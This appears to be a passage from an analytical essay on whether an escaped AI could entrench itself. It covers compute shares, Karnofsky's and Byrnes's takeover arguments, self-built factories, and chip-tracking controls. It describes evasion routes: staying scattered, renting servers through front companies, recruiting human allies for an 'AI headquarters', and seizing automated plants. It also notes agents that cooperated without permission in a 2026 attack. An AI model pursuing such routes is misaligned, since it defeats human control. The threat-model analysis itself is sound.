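If attack and defence are equally easy and the defenders use everything they have, the AI needs half the world's stock of chips. It would hit the 5% limit long before that, so scarcity would bind before the AI was entrenched. Even if each of its chips were as effective as 19 of theirs, it would outmatch the defenders only on reaching the limit. That would take 15 months in the fastest case of the worked example and 66 months in the next fastest.

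Nobody will switch all the world's chips from advertising and software work to fighting an AI they aren't looking for. If defenders use only 1% of their computing, an AI with 5% of the stock has about five times as much as they do. Their advantage in hardware helps only if they can turn it to defence in time. The middle estimate of 0.13% is still reassuring, because the AI would have less computing than defenders using only 1% of theirs. For the AI to match them, attack would have to be nearly eight times as easy as defence.

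### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with merely human abilities could defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

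of work, or about 300 million copies for a year. That is around 6% of the world's working-age population, before the copies earn any money and rent more hardware.

Running that many copies for a year would take about 16 million H100e at their peak speed, or nearly half of what was running in autumn 2026. Karnofsky was imagining AIs running on the computers of about 2036, on their developers' machines and with their developers' approval. A rogue AI with 16,000 H100e could run at most 320,000 such copies, and memory limits would probably reduce that a lot. That is about the size of a very big company's workforce, but the other 99.95% of the world's chips could run about two thousand times as many copies.

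Karnofsky considers the objection that other people's AIs would keep a rogue in check. He answers that they wouldn't if AIs in general had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate against them. The AIs running on the defenders' chips would then side against humans, and the rogue's own share of chips would hardly matter. His disagreement with people who are reassured by the defenders' hardware therefore depends mainly on what the defenders' AIs would do, and counting chips can't settle that. The agents in the July 2026 attack cooperated without permission, but they all came from OpenAI and were doing related tasks, so the attack is weak evidence about whether one company's AI would help another's escape control.

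He also considers a world in which people restrict human-level AI to a tiny fraction of the available computing power. He thinks that could be even more dangerous, because a single escaped AI would have little competition for servers. The sold-out market of 2026 is nearly the opposite, though a crash in demand for AI would bring conditions closer to those he describes.

AIs might also protect themselves without being stronger than everyone else. Karnofsky suggests that they could get human allies to buy property for an "AI headquarters", where they would run servers, build factories and develop weapons. Once the AIs could do enough damage, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. This way, AIs could become hard to confine with much less than half the world's chips. But a headquarters large enough to matter would be as visible from above as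 any large data centre, so the AIs would be safest staying scattered until they could deter an attack.

### Byrnes's argument that attack is easier

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an out-of-control AI would have advantages over a well-behaved one. In a passage that Max Ra quotes on the AI Alignment Forum, he says it could steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, which a well-behaved AI couldn't do. It also wouldn't have to get many different people to agree before it acted. In terms of the formula above, he is arguing that a is well above 1.

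*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) gives more detail on the legal part of this argument. A defensive AI belongs to someone who has to obey the law. A security company's AI can protect its clients' machines but has few rights on anyone else's. A police AI could go further, but only inside its own country and only after someone had broken a law. So if a front company had legally rented and paid for servers running copies of a rogue AI, a defensive AI that found the copies might have no right to delete them.

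Defenders also have to protect every important system, because an attacker might be able to take over by succeeding in a single area, such as engineered disease, even if defences everywhere else were strong.

But otto.barten and Martin also point out that defenders can work openly and may have money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. When a software company fixes a weakness, the fix protects everyone who installs it from every copy of the AI, so a little defensive work can cancel a lot of attacking work. They conclude that the balance between attack and defense varies by area and remains uncertain overall.

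Nobody has measured *a*, and it probably varies with the kind of attack. It might be close to 1, or even below it, for breaking into well-maintained data centres. It could be enormous for spreading a disease, since someone can release a pathogen in an afternoon and a vaccine takes months. The defenders' advantage in hardware is therefore good protection against an AI that tries to out-hack or out-earn everyone, but much weaker protection against one that only tries to cause great damage.

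### Building its own power plants and chip factories

These limits assume that the AI depends on what human industry produces. It could try to raise them by building its own chips and power supply, and power would be easier. One of ProEnergy's 50-megawatt jet-engine generators could run more than 30,000 H100e, or twice what the AI in the worked example needs to be entrenched. The generator would need a gas supply, but solar panels and batteries wouldn't. Spare electricity would do little to help the AI expand, though, because chips were scarcer than power in 2026.

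*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could build much more. Binder assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work humans do, which he says current systems aren't close to, and can also control robots. The robots could then build more robots, along with the factories and machines they use. Today extra factories are of limited use because nobody is available to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes. An automated economy could reinvest nearly all of it.

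To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder used the US government's 2017 records of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that output could double about once a year, or in under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. He thinks the estimate is conservative because it assumes production methods designed for human workers, but it also ignores the rising cost of extracting raw materials.

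These rates are very high for a whole economy but slower than the growth of AI hardware, which has been doubling every seven months. An AI whose own industry doubled yearly would lose share to chip makers while they kept up their recent pace. Chip makers can't sustain that pace forever, partly because they need electricity, and an automated economy could eventually overtake them.

The build-up would also be slow at first. Even with the whole economy taking part, electricity generation in Binder's model takes about four years to double, then two more to double again. A rogue AI would start with far less. If it had $1 billion of automated machinery that doubled every year, it would take about six years to match what TSMC planned to invest in 2026. In the worked example, an AI that doubled its chips every three months was entrenched in 20 months, before it could have finished a chip factory.

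The usual objection to AI-built chip factories is that chipmaking depends on thousands of suppliers, from makers of ultra-pure water and silicon to makers of lithography machines. Several of these suppliers have few or no competitors. Barnett calls chipmaking one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed and notes that new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. An AI could buy from the existing suppliers, as TSMC does, but its new factory would not make it self-sufficient.

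Binder's calculation partly answers the objection, because his 402 industries include the ones that supply chipmakers, and an automated economy would contain them all. It also allows for some tasks that machines can't do. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But the calculation applies much better to a whole country than to an AI in hiding, which would have to hire the suppliers and workers that a country already has, or recreate what they do. His tables also combine many specialised firms into each industry, so they can't show how long it would take to replace the only maker of an essential machine.

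For the next several years, an AI that nobody was hunting still couldn't get many more chips by building its own factories. It could later, if it had human-level abilities and kept a large industrial base.

### Entrenched but still dependent

An AI that is hard to eradicate but relies on human-made chips has a strong reason not to destroy the industry that makes them. Some people conclude that killing everyone would also end the AI, because the power grid would soon fail. Others reply that solar panels would keep working and that the AI would have all the world's existing chips, which might last until it had built enough robots to make more. Better software could also let it do more with the chips it had. This dependence therefore restrains an AI that plans carefully and still needs human-run factories, but less so as robots improve. It wouldn't restrain an AI that didn't care whether it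 survived.

If the AI were cut off from new chips, it could keep running for years on the ones it had. If it had 16,000 H100e and 10% of its remaining chips failed every year, it would take about 44 years to fall to the 160 it needs for one large installation. If 30% failed every year, it would take 13 years. These failure rates are guesses, but any plausible rate would give the AI years to find another supplier.

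Cutting the AI off from new chips would do more to stop it growing. Barnett proposes that governments require each new accelerator to have a tamper-resistant mechanism that reports the chip's location and disables the chip if it fails to report. He also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. If the world's chip capacity kept growing at its average rate since 2022, rules that applied only to new chips would cover about 91% of it within two years. The AI would have to compete for old chips, and would probably earn less as newer ones made the same work cheaper.

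But the older chips would still exist, and an AI could hide a hundred installations among them for years. An entrenched AI's dependence on human-made chips therefore helps people confine it more than it helps them eradicate it. This dependence also does nothing by itself, because suppliers who don't know a customer is a rogue AI will keep selling to it.

The AI might not have to build anything to escape this dependence. Binder expects that once full automation is possible, some country will allow it because the profits would be so large. People would then build fully automated mines, power plants and chip factories. An AI that had survived until then could become self-sufficient by gaining control of these facilities.
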